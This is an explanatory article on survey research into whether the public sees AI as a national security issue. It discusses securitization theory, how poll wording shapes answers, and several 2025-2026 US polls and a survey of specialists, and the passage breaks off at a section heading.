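# Public opinion on AI as a national security issue

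## What it means to see AI as a national security issue

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) as a national security issue is a small field of survey research. It examines whether ordinary people think AI could endanger their country or help defend it, how much this matters to them compared with their other worries, and what they would give up because of it. Governments have mostly made up their minds. The United States and several allies limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly to slow Chinese work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In April 2024 the US government adopted a law requiring the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or face a ban, also in the name of security. The public's views on all this are much less clear.

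In *Public Opinion and National Security*, a 2024 Oxford doctoral thesis, Scott Singer, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked scholars to track "which publics understand AI as a fundamentally national security issue". Singer also asked them to follow changes in the issue's salience, meaning its prominence in people's minds compared with other issues, and to study how people weigh security against money, privacy, the environment and product quality. Singer called this a first step, and few researchers have taken it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, found that only about 11.5% of the papers it covered dealt specifically with security, and several of the findings it reports from them concern autonomous weapons. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from surveys designed for other purposes, and their answers need careful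 interpretation.

### Two meanings of national security

National security, in its narrow sense, means protecting a state against military attack and hostile acts such as espionage. In its wide sense, it also includes protecting whatever keeps a society running, such as power grids, jobs and public order. Scholars of international relations debated the two senses as the Cold War ended. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde contrasted traditionalists, who keep to political and military matters, with "wideners", who add the economy, society and the environment. The three argued for the wider agenda, though Wæver had earlier warned that careless widening would stretch security "until it encompasses the whole social and political agenda".

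Whether people say AI threatens national security can depend on what they take "national security" to mean. Suppose two people both believe that AI will put many people out of work and that no foreign army is about to use it against them. Asked whether AI threatens national security, one might say no because the term makes them think of missiles and spies, while the other says yes because they think of layoffs and unrest. A pollster who doesn't define the term can't distinguish this difference in interpretation from a real disagreement about AI.

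The same ambiguity appears in policy disputes. Singer describes how Ruth Jones, a British member of parliament, argued in 2022 against forcing a Chinese firm to give up a semiconductor factory in Newport, Wales, because it would harm 600 people in her constituency. This is a conflict between security and jobs if security is defined narrowly, but under the wide definition both sides involve security, so it isn't useful to ask people whether they put national security first. Researchers have asked Australians in interviews the more basic question of what security means to them, but most surveys of AI opinion omit it.

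### Four tests that polls often merge

Even with the definition settled, "seeing AI as a security issue" can refer to at least four things. A pollster would need a different question for each:

1. Mention. Asked an open question about AI, does the person bring up security unprompted?
2. Agreement. Does the person say yes, or "major threat", when the pollster names a danger to the country?
3. Ranking. Does the person place that danger above other concerns, either other worries about AI or other national problems?
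4. Cost. Would the person accept a higher price, less privacy or a worse product to reduce the danger?

Carol, an invented survey respondent, drives a delivery van in Ohio. When an interviewer asks what comes to mind when she hears "artificial intelligence", she talks about self-driving trucks and her son's homework. When asked whether hostile countries' use of AI is a threat to the United States, she says it is a major threat, because that sounds right, though she hasn't thought about it before. Given a list of national problems to rank, she puts rent and health care at the top and AI near the bottom. She also says she wouldn't pay 10% more for a phone with no Chinese parts. Carol has passed the agreement test and failed the other three, but a reporter who used only her second answer would count her among the Americans who see AI as a threat to national security.

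People like Carol have a precedent in how Americans saw the atomic bomb. Singer, citing Gabriel Almond's early work on American opinion, notes that 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb in 1946, but fewer thought it was the most important issue facing the country.

People who support a security policy in the abstract do not necessarily accept the sacrifices it would require. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, teaches question wording with an example about military action in Iraq, in which mentioning US casualties changed whether people favored the action.

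None of the four tests is definitive. Most people give only one or two thoughts in answer to an open question, so not mentioning an issue is weak evidence of not caring about it. An issue can rank low and still be a real worry, because only one can come first. And people may accept a trade-off for reasons that have little to do with danger. In Singer's experiment on British attitudes to foreign-made cameras, the preference for British equipment came more from wanting to protect jobs than from understanding the technical risks.

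### The security frame and the race frame

A frame is a way of understanding an issue that emphasizes some of its features. In the security frame, AI is mainly a source of threats to the country or a means of defending it. In the race frame, AI is a contest between countries for leadership, which may bring wealth or prestige as well as security. *Public Opinion Is a Key to America's Global AI Leadership* (Wasser, 2020), written for a defense and foreign policy website, mixes the two frames, as is still common. It lists AI among pressing national security issues and describes it as a technology that can give a country a competitive edge.

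The frames overlap, but they can lead people to want different policies. Someone who fears AI-guided weapons might favor a treaty that slows every country down. Someone who wants their country to win might favor fewer rules and faster building, perhaps only for the sake of good jobs and a rising stock market. Singer's research agenda includes the question of when the public speeds up or resists an arms race, regardless of whether the state's reasons are military or economic. If 70% of some public agreed that their country should lead the world in AI, that would be good evidence of the race frame but, without their reasons, poor evidence of the security frame.

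### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars use "securitization" to mean the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies unusual measures. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, describes the usual sequence. A political leader, an agency or a pressure group presents something as a danger to the survival of the state, or of something else its listeners value, and asks for measures outside ordinary politics. If the audience agrees, the government gains a freer hand. Wæver, who developed the idea in the 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, gave elites most of the power, writing that a thing is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". In the fuller theory that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde published in 1998, leaders can try to securitize an issue and fail. As Léonard and Kaunert summarize that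 theory, an issue is securitized once a speaker has presented it as an existential threat and the audience has accepted the claim.

Baele and Thomson say a securitization succeeds when the audience accepts both the description of the threat and the extraordinary measures. These correspond roughly to the agreement test and the cost test in Carol's interview. A poll in which most people call AI a threat therefore shows, at best, that they accept the first.

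Opinion polls used to check the theory can miss the relevant audience, which need not be the general public. When an agency issues a technical export rule, it may have to persuade only a few dozen legislators and company executives, whom a national survey would miss. Scholars in this tradition also mostly regard securitization as a loss, because it moves a question out of normal democratic argument and gives power to the executive. On their view, a public that declines to treat AI as a security emergency hasn't necessarily misunderstood the issue.

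### Whether public opinion matters here

For about two decades after the Second World War, most specialists thought the public's views on foreign affairs were hardly worth consulting. Holsti (1992), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Policy*, reviews this position, which scholars call the Almond–Lippmann consensus after the political scientist Almond and the journalist Walter Lippmann. It held that mass opinion on foreign affairs is too volatile to base policy on, lacks coherent structure, and has little effect on what governments do.

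Lippmann argued in the 1920s that people busy earning a living have neither the time nor the inclination to follow distant events, so the pictures of the world in their heads are unreliable. Almond worried about the public's moods, and in 1956 he told an audience at the National War College that the public was often "apathetic when it should be concerned, and panicky when it should be calm". The political scientist Philip Converse provided data to support such doubts. He found that people's answers in 1956 only modestly predicted their answers two years later, and concluded that many of them had "non-attitudes", responses with no settled opinion behind them. One State Department official summed up the department's outlook on the public's influence as "To hell with public opinion".

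The Vietnam War led researchers to re-examine the evidence, and the claim that public opinion was volatile held up worst. William Caspary pointed out in 1970 that Almond had relied heavily on a single question, which asked people to name the most important issue of the day. Answers to that question change with the news. On a broader set of questions, Caspary found steady support for an active American role abroad. Almond had mistaken changes in which issue people ranked first for changes in what they believed, and it is just as easy to make that mistake about AI.

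Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro then examined more than 6,000 questions that American pollsters had asked since the 1930s, almost a fifth of which had been asked at least twice. Counting a difference of 6 percentage points as real change, they found a good deal of stability, as much on foreign policy as on domestic policy. Most abrupt shifts in foreign policy opinion followed wars, confrontations or crises. Totals can stay the same when individuals switch in opposite directions, but studies that corrected for measurement error found individuals' foreign policy attitudes as stable as their domestic ones.

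Holsti is emphatic that the public knows little, and none of this work showed otherwise. Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley tested the explanation that people derive answers on particular policies from a few general attitudes, such as how they feel about military force. If that holds for AI, a respondent who has never heard of a model evaluation or an export license can still give a stable answer about AI and China, though that answer may mostly reflect how they feel about China.

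The evidence that public opinion influences policy is more mixed. Page and Shapiro identified 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy subsequently changed in 231 of those cases, and in 153 of the 231 it moved the same way as opinion. People quote the resulting 66%, but policy moved with opinion in 43% of all 357 cases. Those matches don't prove that the public led, since presidents work hard to persuade the public to support what they already intend to do.

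Detailed studies suggest that public opinion can influence security policy. Thomas Graham examined more than 500 opinion surveys alongside government records on four arms control decisions, and found that public opinion affected every stage from agenda setting to implementation. From interviews about the withdrawal of US Marines from Lebanon in 1984, Philip Powlick found that public opinion mattered to many mid-level officials but apparently less to President Reagan. More recently, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo ran experiments with members of the Israeli parliament. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, the legislators were more willing to use force when the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying public opinion.

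Holsti (1996) concluded that public attitudes are quite stable, have at least some structure, and are often a significant factor in foreign policy decisions. That seems about right, and it is reason enough to measure public views on AI, though a poll result is not a forecast of policy.

### Singer's case that technology brings security closer

Singer argues that public opinion matters even for technology, which skeptics could call an exception because it is so hard for outsiders to follow. The argument starts with history. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, public alarm helped push the United States into a space race its leaders had hoped to avoid. Fear of a "missile gap" led Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy to propose larger defense budgets than the military required. In 1930s Britain, by contrast, a public wary of the expense held back preparations against German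 bombing. Few of the people involved understood rockets or aircraft. As Singer concedes, the examples also suggest that public influence can be both large and unhelpful.

Singer's newer argument is that today's technologies bring security questions to individuals in ways that nuclear weapons never did. Almond thought most Americans had little reason to learn about foreign policy because it made no difference to their careers. Singer sees three ways that has changed.

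The first route is consumption. People buy and use dual-use technologies, which have a civilian purpose but can also serve military, intelligence or other harmful ends. A phone or an app may send data to a company that a foreign government can pressure, and a government that buys cameras for public places makes a similar choice for everyone. The second is production. Workers in particular towns make chips and other strategic goods, and keeping a lead in them can mean higher taxes or prices, which is why Singer also ran an experiment in Taiwan on paying to protect its semiconductor industry. The last is experience, since technology changes what conflict is like for people who live through it. Israel's Iron Dome system greatly reduced the deaths and damage from rockets, but Singer found that exposure to warning sirens during the 2014 war with Hamas was still associated with more support for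 hawkish policies.

The scheme is useful, and AI fits it fairly well. Millions of people use chatbots, some work in the industries that supply them, and armies have begun to use AI to select targets. But contact with a technology does not by itself make people think about security. Someone who opens a chatbot every morning may see it only as a writing tool, and heavy TikTok users have an obvious reason to play down its risks. Singer plots public salience and closeness to daily life on separate axes for this sort of reason. The thesis also tests its claims on cameras, semiconductors and rocket sirens, so applying them to frontier AI is still conjecture.

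### How researchers measure it

The simplest tool is the open question, which people answer in their own words. Pollsters call such answers unprompted. Only an open question can show whether people think of security without being prompted. Prompted answers are choices from options that the pollster supplies, and the Pew Research Center warns that the selection, description, number and order of the options can all influence the result. Ranked lists are also prompted, so an item's position depends partly on what else is on the list.

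Pollsters detect change by repeating a question, either with a fresh sample each time or with a panel of the same people. They have to keep the wording the same and, as far as possible, the question's place in the survey. Cross-national surveys ask the same question in several countries, but translation can change its meaning. Singer points out that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese and American respondents may be answering different questions about AI.

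Trade-off questions make people choose between two things they may want. A February 2026 poll of 1,976 US adults by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that 29% thought companies should have to give the military full access to ensure national security. Among Democrats, 58% chose an alternative that mentioned bans on use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, as did 43% of Republicans. Such questions come closer than "is this a threat?" to testing what people would give up, but the pollster picks the two options and respondents don't have to give up anything.

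In a framing experiment, randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of an issue and then answer the same question, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the description. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* reports one from 2015 on autonomous weapons. Support among Americans was 61% when the text described the weapons as protecting US soldiers and as more effective than the alternatives, but 41% when it described them as offensive and no more effective. Because the descriptions differed in both the weapons' purpose and their effectiveness, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

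Some experiments use a vignette, a short invented situation whose details vary at random. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between products or policies whose features, such as price, quality and country of origin, also vary at random, and the researcher estimates how much each feature affects their choices. Purchasing experiments of this kind can show that people will pay more to avoid a rival's technology, but they are less good for measuring how much more. Singer doubts that surveys can reveal in absolute terms what Americans would pay to stay ahead of China in frontier AI, and thinks their value is in showing general patterns and divisions within a country.

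Finally, researchers can look at whether people and companies keep using a product after officials warn them about it. These decisions involve real prices and the real inconvenience of switching. But usage records don't include motives, and someone who keeps a banned or suspect app may have weighed the risk and accepted it, or may never have heard the warning.

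## What Americans name, fear and rank when asked about AI

Americans rarely mention national security when they explain in their own words why AI worries them. But when a pollster names a security threat, large majorities agree that it is real, and in one 2025 poll national security ranked first on a list of AI issues. Most of this difference comes from how the questions are asked.

### Reasons in people's own words

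In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults and found that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Only 25% rated its benefits that highly. Pew asked 1,515 of those who rated the risks highly to give their main reason, and sorted the answers into categories.

The most common worry in Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) was the erosion of human abilities and connections, at 27%, mostly because people feared that AI would make us dependent or lazy. Another 18% worried about the accuracy of information, 17% about whether humans can control AI, 11% about people using it for scams, hacking and other bad purposes, and 9% about jobs. A schoolteacher wrote about children who no longer have to struggle to learn, and a man in his thirties wrote that AI produces misinformation much faster than people do.

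Pew's categories include nothing about war, China, foreign governments or national security. One category is "privacy/security concerns", at 3%, but the pairing suggests that these people meant their personal data. Some answers about foreign threats may be counted in other categories. Someone who wrote about Chinese hackers could be among the 11%, someone who feared a robot war could be among the 9% who mentioned AI taking over, and another 6% of answers were classed as "other". But Pew listed separately reasons that only 1% of people gave, such as harm to creativity, so answers about foreign threats were probably rare.

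National security includes using AI to defend the country, and that is missing from people's answers too. Pew asked 687 people who rated AI's benefits as high for the main reason they did so. The most common answer was efficiency, at 41%, and 13% mentioned health, medicine and scientific research. No category of answers concerned defense.

The wording probably contributed to this. A question about risks "for society" leads people to think of schools, workplaces and the news, and asking for the main reason limits them to one worry. Pew also asked only people who thought the risks were high, and 16% of them gave no answer.

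A second open question, worded differently, helps check this result. Civiqs, a polling firm that tracks opinion daily through an online panel, found in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) that 65% of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. When Civiqs asked people in what ways they thought AI was unsafe, the most common theme was misinformation and mistakes (21%), followed by malicious use (14%), lack of control and regulation (12%), dependence and loss of critical thinking (11%) and jobs (9%). Deepfakes and AI becoming autonomous each had 8%. None of the 11 themes was national security.

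Civiqs respondents may have cited mistakes so often because people use the word "unsafe" about faulty products. Only 3% of Pew's respondents gave AI's own errors as their main reason. Civiqs also placed each person under the concern they expressed most strongly and had no "other" category, so it must have put unusual answers under one of its 11 themes. Its description of malicious use includes governments that spread propaganda, so a few respondents may have been thinking of the Russian or Chinese government. Still, neither pollster ended up with a national security category, even though they used different questions and coding schemes, which is fairly good evidence that few Americans had the subject in mind in mid-2025.

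### Threats that the pollster names

People readily agree that a threat is likely when pollsters name a specific one. In 2025 the polling company Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% of Americans thought it very likely (43%) or somewhat likely (44%) that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

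An earlier poll had similar results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which Morning Consult conducted among 2,076 registered voters that February, asked how likely foreign actors were to use AI to harm the country, with no time limit and with cyberattacks, espionage and surveillance as examples. Of all respondents, 76% said it was likely and 12% had no opinion. Among those with an opinion, 87% said it was likely, the same as Gallup's figure. In both polls, 43% of the whole sample chose "very likely".

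So the belief is widespread and doesn't seem to depend much on the wording. But it is easy to agree with, because one attack in 20 years would make Gallup's respondents right. Gallup's summary also doesn't define "attack", which could cover anything from stolen passwords to guided missiles. And the question is about likelihood, so the 87% would include people like Carol, the van driver from Ohio, who can think something very likely without worrying about it much.

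Gallup's respondents were much less united on whether advancing AI would make national security risks better or worse. Vigers and Lall report that 37% said better, 41% worse and 15% neutral, while 8% didn't know. The two results are compatible, since a person can expect hostile governments to use AI and also expect American intelligence agencies to use it well. More respondents thought AI would improve military threat detection and intelligence analysis than thought it would harm them, but 20% to 32% were unsure about each of the five areas of military work in the survey.

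Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) takes its headline from the more attention-grabbing of the two findings. The article also reports that 37% of respondents expected AI to help national security, compared with 43% for the economy and 61% for scientific research. A headline saying that Americans were divided about AI and security would have been just as accurate.

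Expectations of an attack were similar across demographic groups, but answers to Gallup's better-or-worse question varied. Adults under 40, women, Democrats and people who don't use AI were more pessimistic, while people aged 65 and over, men, Republicans and AI users were more optimistic. Some of this variation seems to reflect general feelings about AI, and people who say AI will make national security risks worse may mostly be expressing a broader pessimism about it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, shows a similar pattern in views of AI's overall effect on the country. In June and July 2026, 54% of non-users expected that effect to be negative over the next decade, compared with 29% of heavy users, and adults under 30 were more negative than those aged 65 and over.

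Mentioning a rival does increase support for AI weapons. In the same Gallup survey, 48% of respondents opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use against other countries and 39% supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations had developed them first, 53% were in favor and 32% against.

A year later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about harm from autonomous AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The poll, published that September, followed public warnings about rogue agents.

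The 52% doesn't isolate concern about national security, because the humans who might misuse AI include scammers, employers, AI companies and the US government as well as hostile states, and the question asked about harm to humanity rather than to the country. The ranking may also depend on the question format. Among Pew's respondents, who could write anything, 17% raised human control of AI and 11% raised bad uses, the reverse of Quinnipiac's order. Pew's control category is broader than rogue agents, though, since it includes people who felt that nobody was in charge.

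Quinnipiac also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Pew's open question, 9% of those who saw high risks wrote about AI taking over, which is about 5% of all adults. The news had changed between the two surveys, and fear of a takeover is not quite the same as fear of extinction, but the size of the gap suggests that prompting greatly increases apparent concern about dramatic dangers in general, not just those to national security.

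### Where security falls on a list

The earliest thorough comparison of AI issues dates from June 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. For *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2020) surveyed 2,000 Americans about 13 problems that AI might cause. Each person saw five problems, chosen at random, with short descriptions. They estimated how likely each problem was to affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated, from 0 to 3, how important it was for governments and tech companies to manage it carefully.

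Data privacy, AI-assisted cyberattacks, surveillance and digital manipulation ranked highest. A US–China arms race was in a middle group, with unemployment, self-driving cars and bias in hiring, that people thought was about seven percentage points less likely. All 13 problems had average importance scores between 2 and 3, so people considered all of them important and the differences were small. Importance ratings varied more by age than by problem. Across the list, 85% of Americans older than 73 called each problem very important, compared with 40% of those younger than 38.

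Two of the item descriptions make it hard to tell how much respondents were worried about national security. The cyberattack item covered attacks on governments and power grids, but also phishing emails to individuals. The arms race item was about preventing escalation, and described the risk that the United States and China might both deploy military systems they couldn't control. Respondents who rated it highly were worried about the race, but may not have been worried that the United States would lose it.

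Zhang and Dafoe also found that people rated the failure of critical AI systems as slightly less important than ordinary misbehavior by AI, even though the description of such a failure mentioned the deaths of 10% or more of all humans. They concluded that people rated outcomes as less important when they thought them improbable. People might judge a war started by AI the same way, in which case a low rank would partly reflect how unlikely they think it is.

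Security's rank varies across more recent lists. It came first in the February 2025 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation. *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation*, by Smeltz and El Baz, describes a June 2025 survey of 1,022 adults by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the polling firm Ipsos, in which a security item came third of five. The Annenberg surveys asked about AI's expected effect in 13 areas, including US competition with China. Competing with China came last among the government priorities described in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times about an October 2026 poll by the AP and the research organization NORC.

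| Poll | What people did | Highest items | Item closest to national security | Jobs or workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, February 2025 | Selected every AI issue the Trump administration should address | National security 63%, misinformation 57% | AI's impact on national security, 63% | 46% |
| Smeltz and El Baz, June 2025 | Rated threats from AI and quantum computing (% "critical") | Misinformation 62%, loss of data privacy 58% | Hostile actors decrypting critical data infrastructure, 51% | 45% |
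| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–July 2026 | Predicted AI's effect over ten years (% negative) | Privacy 69%, children's safety online 61% | US competition with China, 43% | 58% |
| Los Angeles Times on AP-NORC, October 2026 | Rated government priorities (% "extremely" or "very" important) | Human control and protecting workers, each about 80% | Competing with China, just under half | About 80% |

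The sponsor of the first poll used it to make the strongest claim. *Poll*, MacKenzie's press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, announced that national security concerns "top the list of voter priorities". Voters could select as many as they liked of seven named issues: national security, job loss, misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, copyright, and education. They could also write in another issue or choose none. The results therefore show how many people thought each issue deserved some attention from the administration, but not which issue came first for anyone. A voter who cared mainly about deepfakes and also ticked national security counted equally toward both.

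The list did not include keeping AI under human control or privacy, which did very well in the other surveys that included it. The list was the eighth question in the published questionnaire, and most of the seven before it concerned China or national security. The first stated that China had caught up with the United States in AI. If Morning Consult asked the questions in the published order, voters had been thinking about foreign threats for several minutes when they reached the list.

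Asking what an administration should address may also make people more likely to choose national security, since defending the country is an obvious job for the government. In a survey with the Telescope foundation, Gallup (2025) found that 96% of Americans thought the government should handle AI-related threats to national security, including 62% who wanted it to take the lead over businesses. By comparison, 68% thought the government was at least partly responsible for reducing the harm from job displacement. People could therefore worry more about jobs and still be more likely to choose national security from a list of tasks for the president.

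Americans for Responsible Innovation is an advocacy group, and MacKenzie's release quotes one of its officials urging Congress to do more about AI's national security risks. The group published its full questionnaire, which is why these problems are visible, and there's no sign that anyone tampered with the numbers. But sponsors can influence a result just by choosing what to ask about, what to leave out and which number to announce.

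The same poll opened with a more useful question, which asked voters to pick the statement closest to their view of China's progress in AI. 47% chose the one about undermining national security and making Americans less safe, 30% chose the one about overtaking the US economy and eliminating jobs, and 23% were not concerned. Few surveys make people choose between a security reason and an economic reason to worry about China. However, voters could not choose both, and the introduction had already presented China's progress as rapid and complete. The result suggests that treating AI as a security issue appeals to many voters when the subject is China.

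The item closest to national security in the AP-NORC poll was about competing with China, which belongs to the race frame. Some people might also see keeping AI under human control, one of the two top priorities, as a security issue, broadly defined. The poll is good evidence that Americans rank winning the race below human control and jobs, but it is much weaker evidence of how they rank protection from attack.

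The people the Associated Press interviewed fit that reading. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, didn't see why China's work on AI should stop the United States from being more humane about its own. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with China highly important, but majorities of both parties agreed on workers and human control.

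In Annenberg's survey, only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect on US competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one. This question is harder to interpret because respondents could choose "negative" out of fear that America would fall behind or that the competition would become more hostile. That ambiguity may be why 30% were unsure, the highest share for any of the 13 areas.

Despite these differences, misinformation got similar figures in the two 2025 polls (57% and 62%), as did jobs (46% and 45%). The security item ranked first when it described national security in general, but third when it described a technical danger involving encrypted data and the list also included privacy. In the 2026 polls, the item was competition with China, and it ranked well below jobs. The surveys differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but Americans seem to rank national security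 higher when it is described broadly than when it is described as competition with China.

### How much it matters to lead

Two surveys asked directly whether the United States should lead the world in AI, and their results appear to disagree. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the policy research organization RAND, describes a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans in which 72% rated the importance of the country being the world leader in developing and using AI at 6 or more out of 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in developing AI.

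RAND's 72% and Pew's 43%, measured a year apart, count answers differently, so they don't show a 29-point fall in support. RAND's respondents picked a number from 0 to 10, and the 72% includes everyone above the midpoint. Pew's respondents chose among verbal labels, and the 43% leaves out the 34% who said "somewhat important". Including them would raise Pew's figure to 77%. Counting only scores of 9 and 10 would lower RAND's to about 44%.

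| Where the line falls | RAND, spring 2025 | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 or 10 out of 10: 44% | Extremely or very important: 43% |
| Loose | 6 or more out of 10: 72% | At least somewhat important: 77% |

The close match depends on counting only answers of 9 or higher as "very important". Nobody knows whether the right cutoff is 9 or 8, and with 8 RAND's figure would be 56%. Still, the two surveys are compatible with a public whose views hardly changed. About four in ten Americans feel strongly about leading in AI, a similar share are mildly in favor, and roughly a fifth don't much care. RAND described its result as a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a must-win competition, which seems too strong for a number that includes people who answered 6.

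RAND labeled zero on its scale "unimportant" and 10 "critical to U.S. national interest", and 37% of respondents chose 10. The national interest includes military safety, prosperity, good jobs, scientific prestige and influence over other countries. Someone who thinks AI will decide which country gets rich could therefore choose 10 without thinking about weapons. The label may also have raised the scores a little, because denying that American leadership is in the national interest sounds unpatriotic. Neither RAND nor Pew asked for reasons, so both questions measure the race frame.

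RAND has some indirect evidence about those reasons. Its survey also asked how concerned people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and the answers were nearly identical, with 72% again scoring 6 or more and 38% choosing 10. With sex, education and age taken into account, people who said they were more familiar with AI applications such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars thought American leadership more important, but they were not noticeably more or less worried about Chinese leadership.

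RAND interprets the results to mean that many people want the United States to lead because they see an opportunity in AI, while concern about Chinese leadership comes from their view of China in general. This fits Hurwitz and Peffley's work on general attitudes, but other explanations are possible. Respondents rated their own familiarity with AI, and people who like AI may both use it more and want their country to be good at it. Concern about China also rises slightly with familiarity in RAND's chart, so the contrast is one of degree. Still, if people feared Chinese AI mainly because of what AI can do, those who know the technology would probably differ more from those who don't.

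In Pew's survey, 56% of Americans aged 65 and over called U.S. leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The share was 14 points higher among men than women, and 20 points higher among Republicans than Democrats. Gallup found that older people, men and Republicans were also more optimistic about AI's effect on national security. Support for leadership was therefore broadly stronger in the groups less inclined to think AI is making the country less safe. Group averages can't show what any individual believes, but these give reason not to treat support for leadership as a measure of fear.

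Pew found that only 12% of Americans believed the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, while 36% believed China was ahead, 18% believed the two were level, and 33% weren't sure. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to put the United States ahead, but 36% of each group put China ahead.

### The public and the specialists

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security professionals, conducted between April and July 2026. The respondents were current and former officials, military officers and technical experts, and almost half had worked for the Defense Department. Asked about threats to US national security, 72% placed misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three, and automated disinformation came next.

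The specialists' two leading threats resemble concerns that ordinary Americans raise unprompted. In Civiqs' open question, misinformation and mistakes came first and malicious use second, and both themes appear in Pew's results. But the specialists were thinking of adversaries of the United States, while the public's answers are mostly about scammers, hackers, unreliable chatbots and fake videos. A foreign campaign of false videos would fit both descriptions, though a member of the public who saw it might never think of it as a national security matter.

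The comparison is partly unfair because the specialists were asked about national security, so they were unlikely to mention job losses or lazy students, while Pew's respondents could name any risk to society. Nobody seems to have asked both groups the same open question. The specialist sample was also small, and the institute chose people for their relevant experience rather than at random. Some 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The institute's partner and supporter was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Accordingly, some questions were about catastrophe, defined in the survey as the deaths of at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause one by 2050.

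The specialists also raised dangers that are absent from the categories in the public's open answers. Among them, 62% named mistaken or ambiguous warnings of an attack as a top risk of using AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons. On biology, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. And 54% expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. Much government policy rests on these scenarios, which ordinary people have little reason to come across.

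The specialists' answers on cyberattacks were mixed in the same way as the public's answers to Gallup. While 57% expected AI to favor attackers in the near term, 88% expected significant or transformational gains for cyber defense. People who know the subject well can evidently expect both more attacks and better protection, so the public's 87% and its near-even split on national security risks need not be a sign of confusion.

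## How concern and framing change across repeated surveys

Americans grew more negative about AI between 2025 and 2026, but only returned to roughly their 2023 level. Hardly anyone names AI or technology as the country's most important problem. Pollsters have rarely repeated a question about whether AI is a security issue, so it is harder to tell whether more people now see it as one. The closest available questions mostly show little change or a slight decline since 2025.

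*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, but still lists a lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps.

### What counts as a change

To show that a public has begun to see AI as a security issue, a pollster has to ask the same question about AI and security at least twice, using comparable samples. A rise in general worry about AI isn't enough evidence, since people might be worrying more about their jobs.

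Two polls from 2026 gave similar results, but they can't establish whether opinion changed between them. In late July, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of American adult citizens thought AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% told the AP and NORC in October that it was developing too fast. Together, the figures suggest that opinion barely moved, but the pollsters used different wording, and YouGov draws its samples from a panel of volunteers. If the AP-NORC method produced figures five points lower than YouGov's, the comparison would hide a real rise of five points.

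Chance matters too, even when the wording and the method stay the same. Suppose two polls each interview 1,000 people picked at random, and about half of each sample agrees with some statement. The standard error of each percentage, which is the typical size of the error that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everyone, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0158, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The sampling errors of the two polls are independent, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single poll, or about 2.2 points. To be significant at the usual 95% level, a change must exceed 1.96 times this, or about 4.4 points. A rise from 50% to 55% is therefore significant, but a rise to 54% is not.

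In practice the threshold is higher because pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Weighting makes the results noisier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer 2026 survey, meaning that weighting multiplied the variance by 1.67. The threshold grows by the square root of that number, from 4.4 points to 5.7, so Page and Shapiro's rule of counting only differences of at least 6 points looks about right for polls of this size.

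Changes within subgroups must be much larger to be statistically significant. With 200 young adults in each poll, the threshold is nearly 10 percentage points before accounting for weighting. The threshold is lower for percentages close to 0 or 100. When opinion hasn't changed, about one comparison in 20 will still pass the test by chance, so a long questionnaire will probably produce a few false trends.

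A real change in opinion may not be the one a survey is meant to measure, because concern, salience and framing can change separately. Suppose Carol, the van driver from Ohio, worries more about self-driving trucks than she did a year ago. She is more concerned about AI but still understands it in the same way. If she decides that AI is now the country's most urgent problem, it has become more salient to her, perhaps still because of the trucks. Her framing changes only when she starts thinking about AI in terms of hostile governments or national defense, and she could do that without becoming more worried overall.

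### General worry

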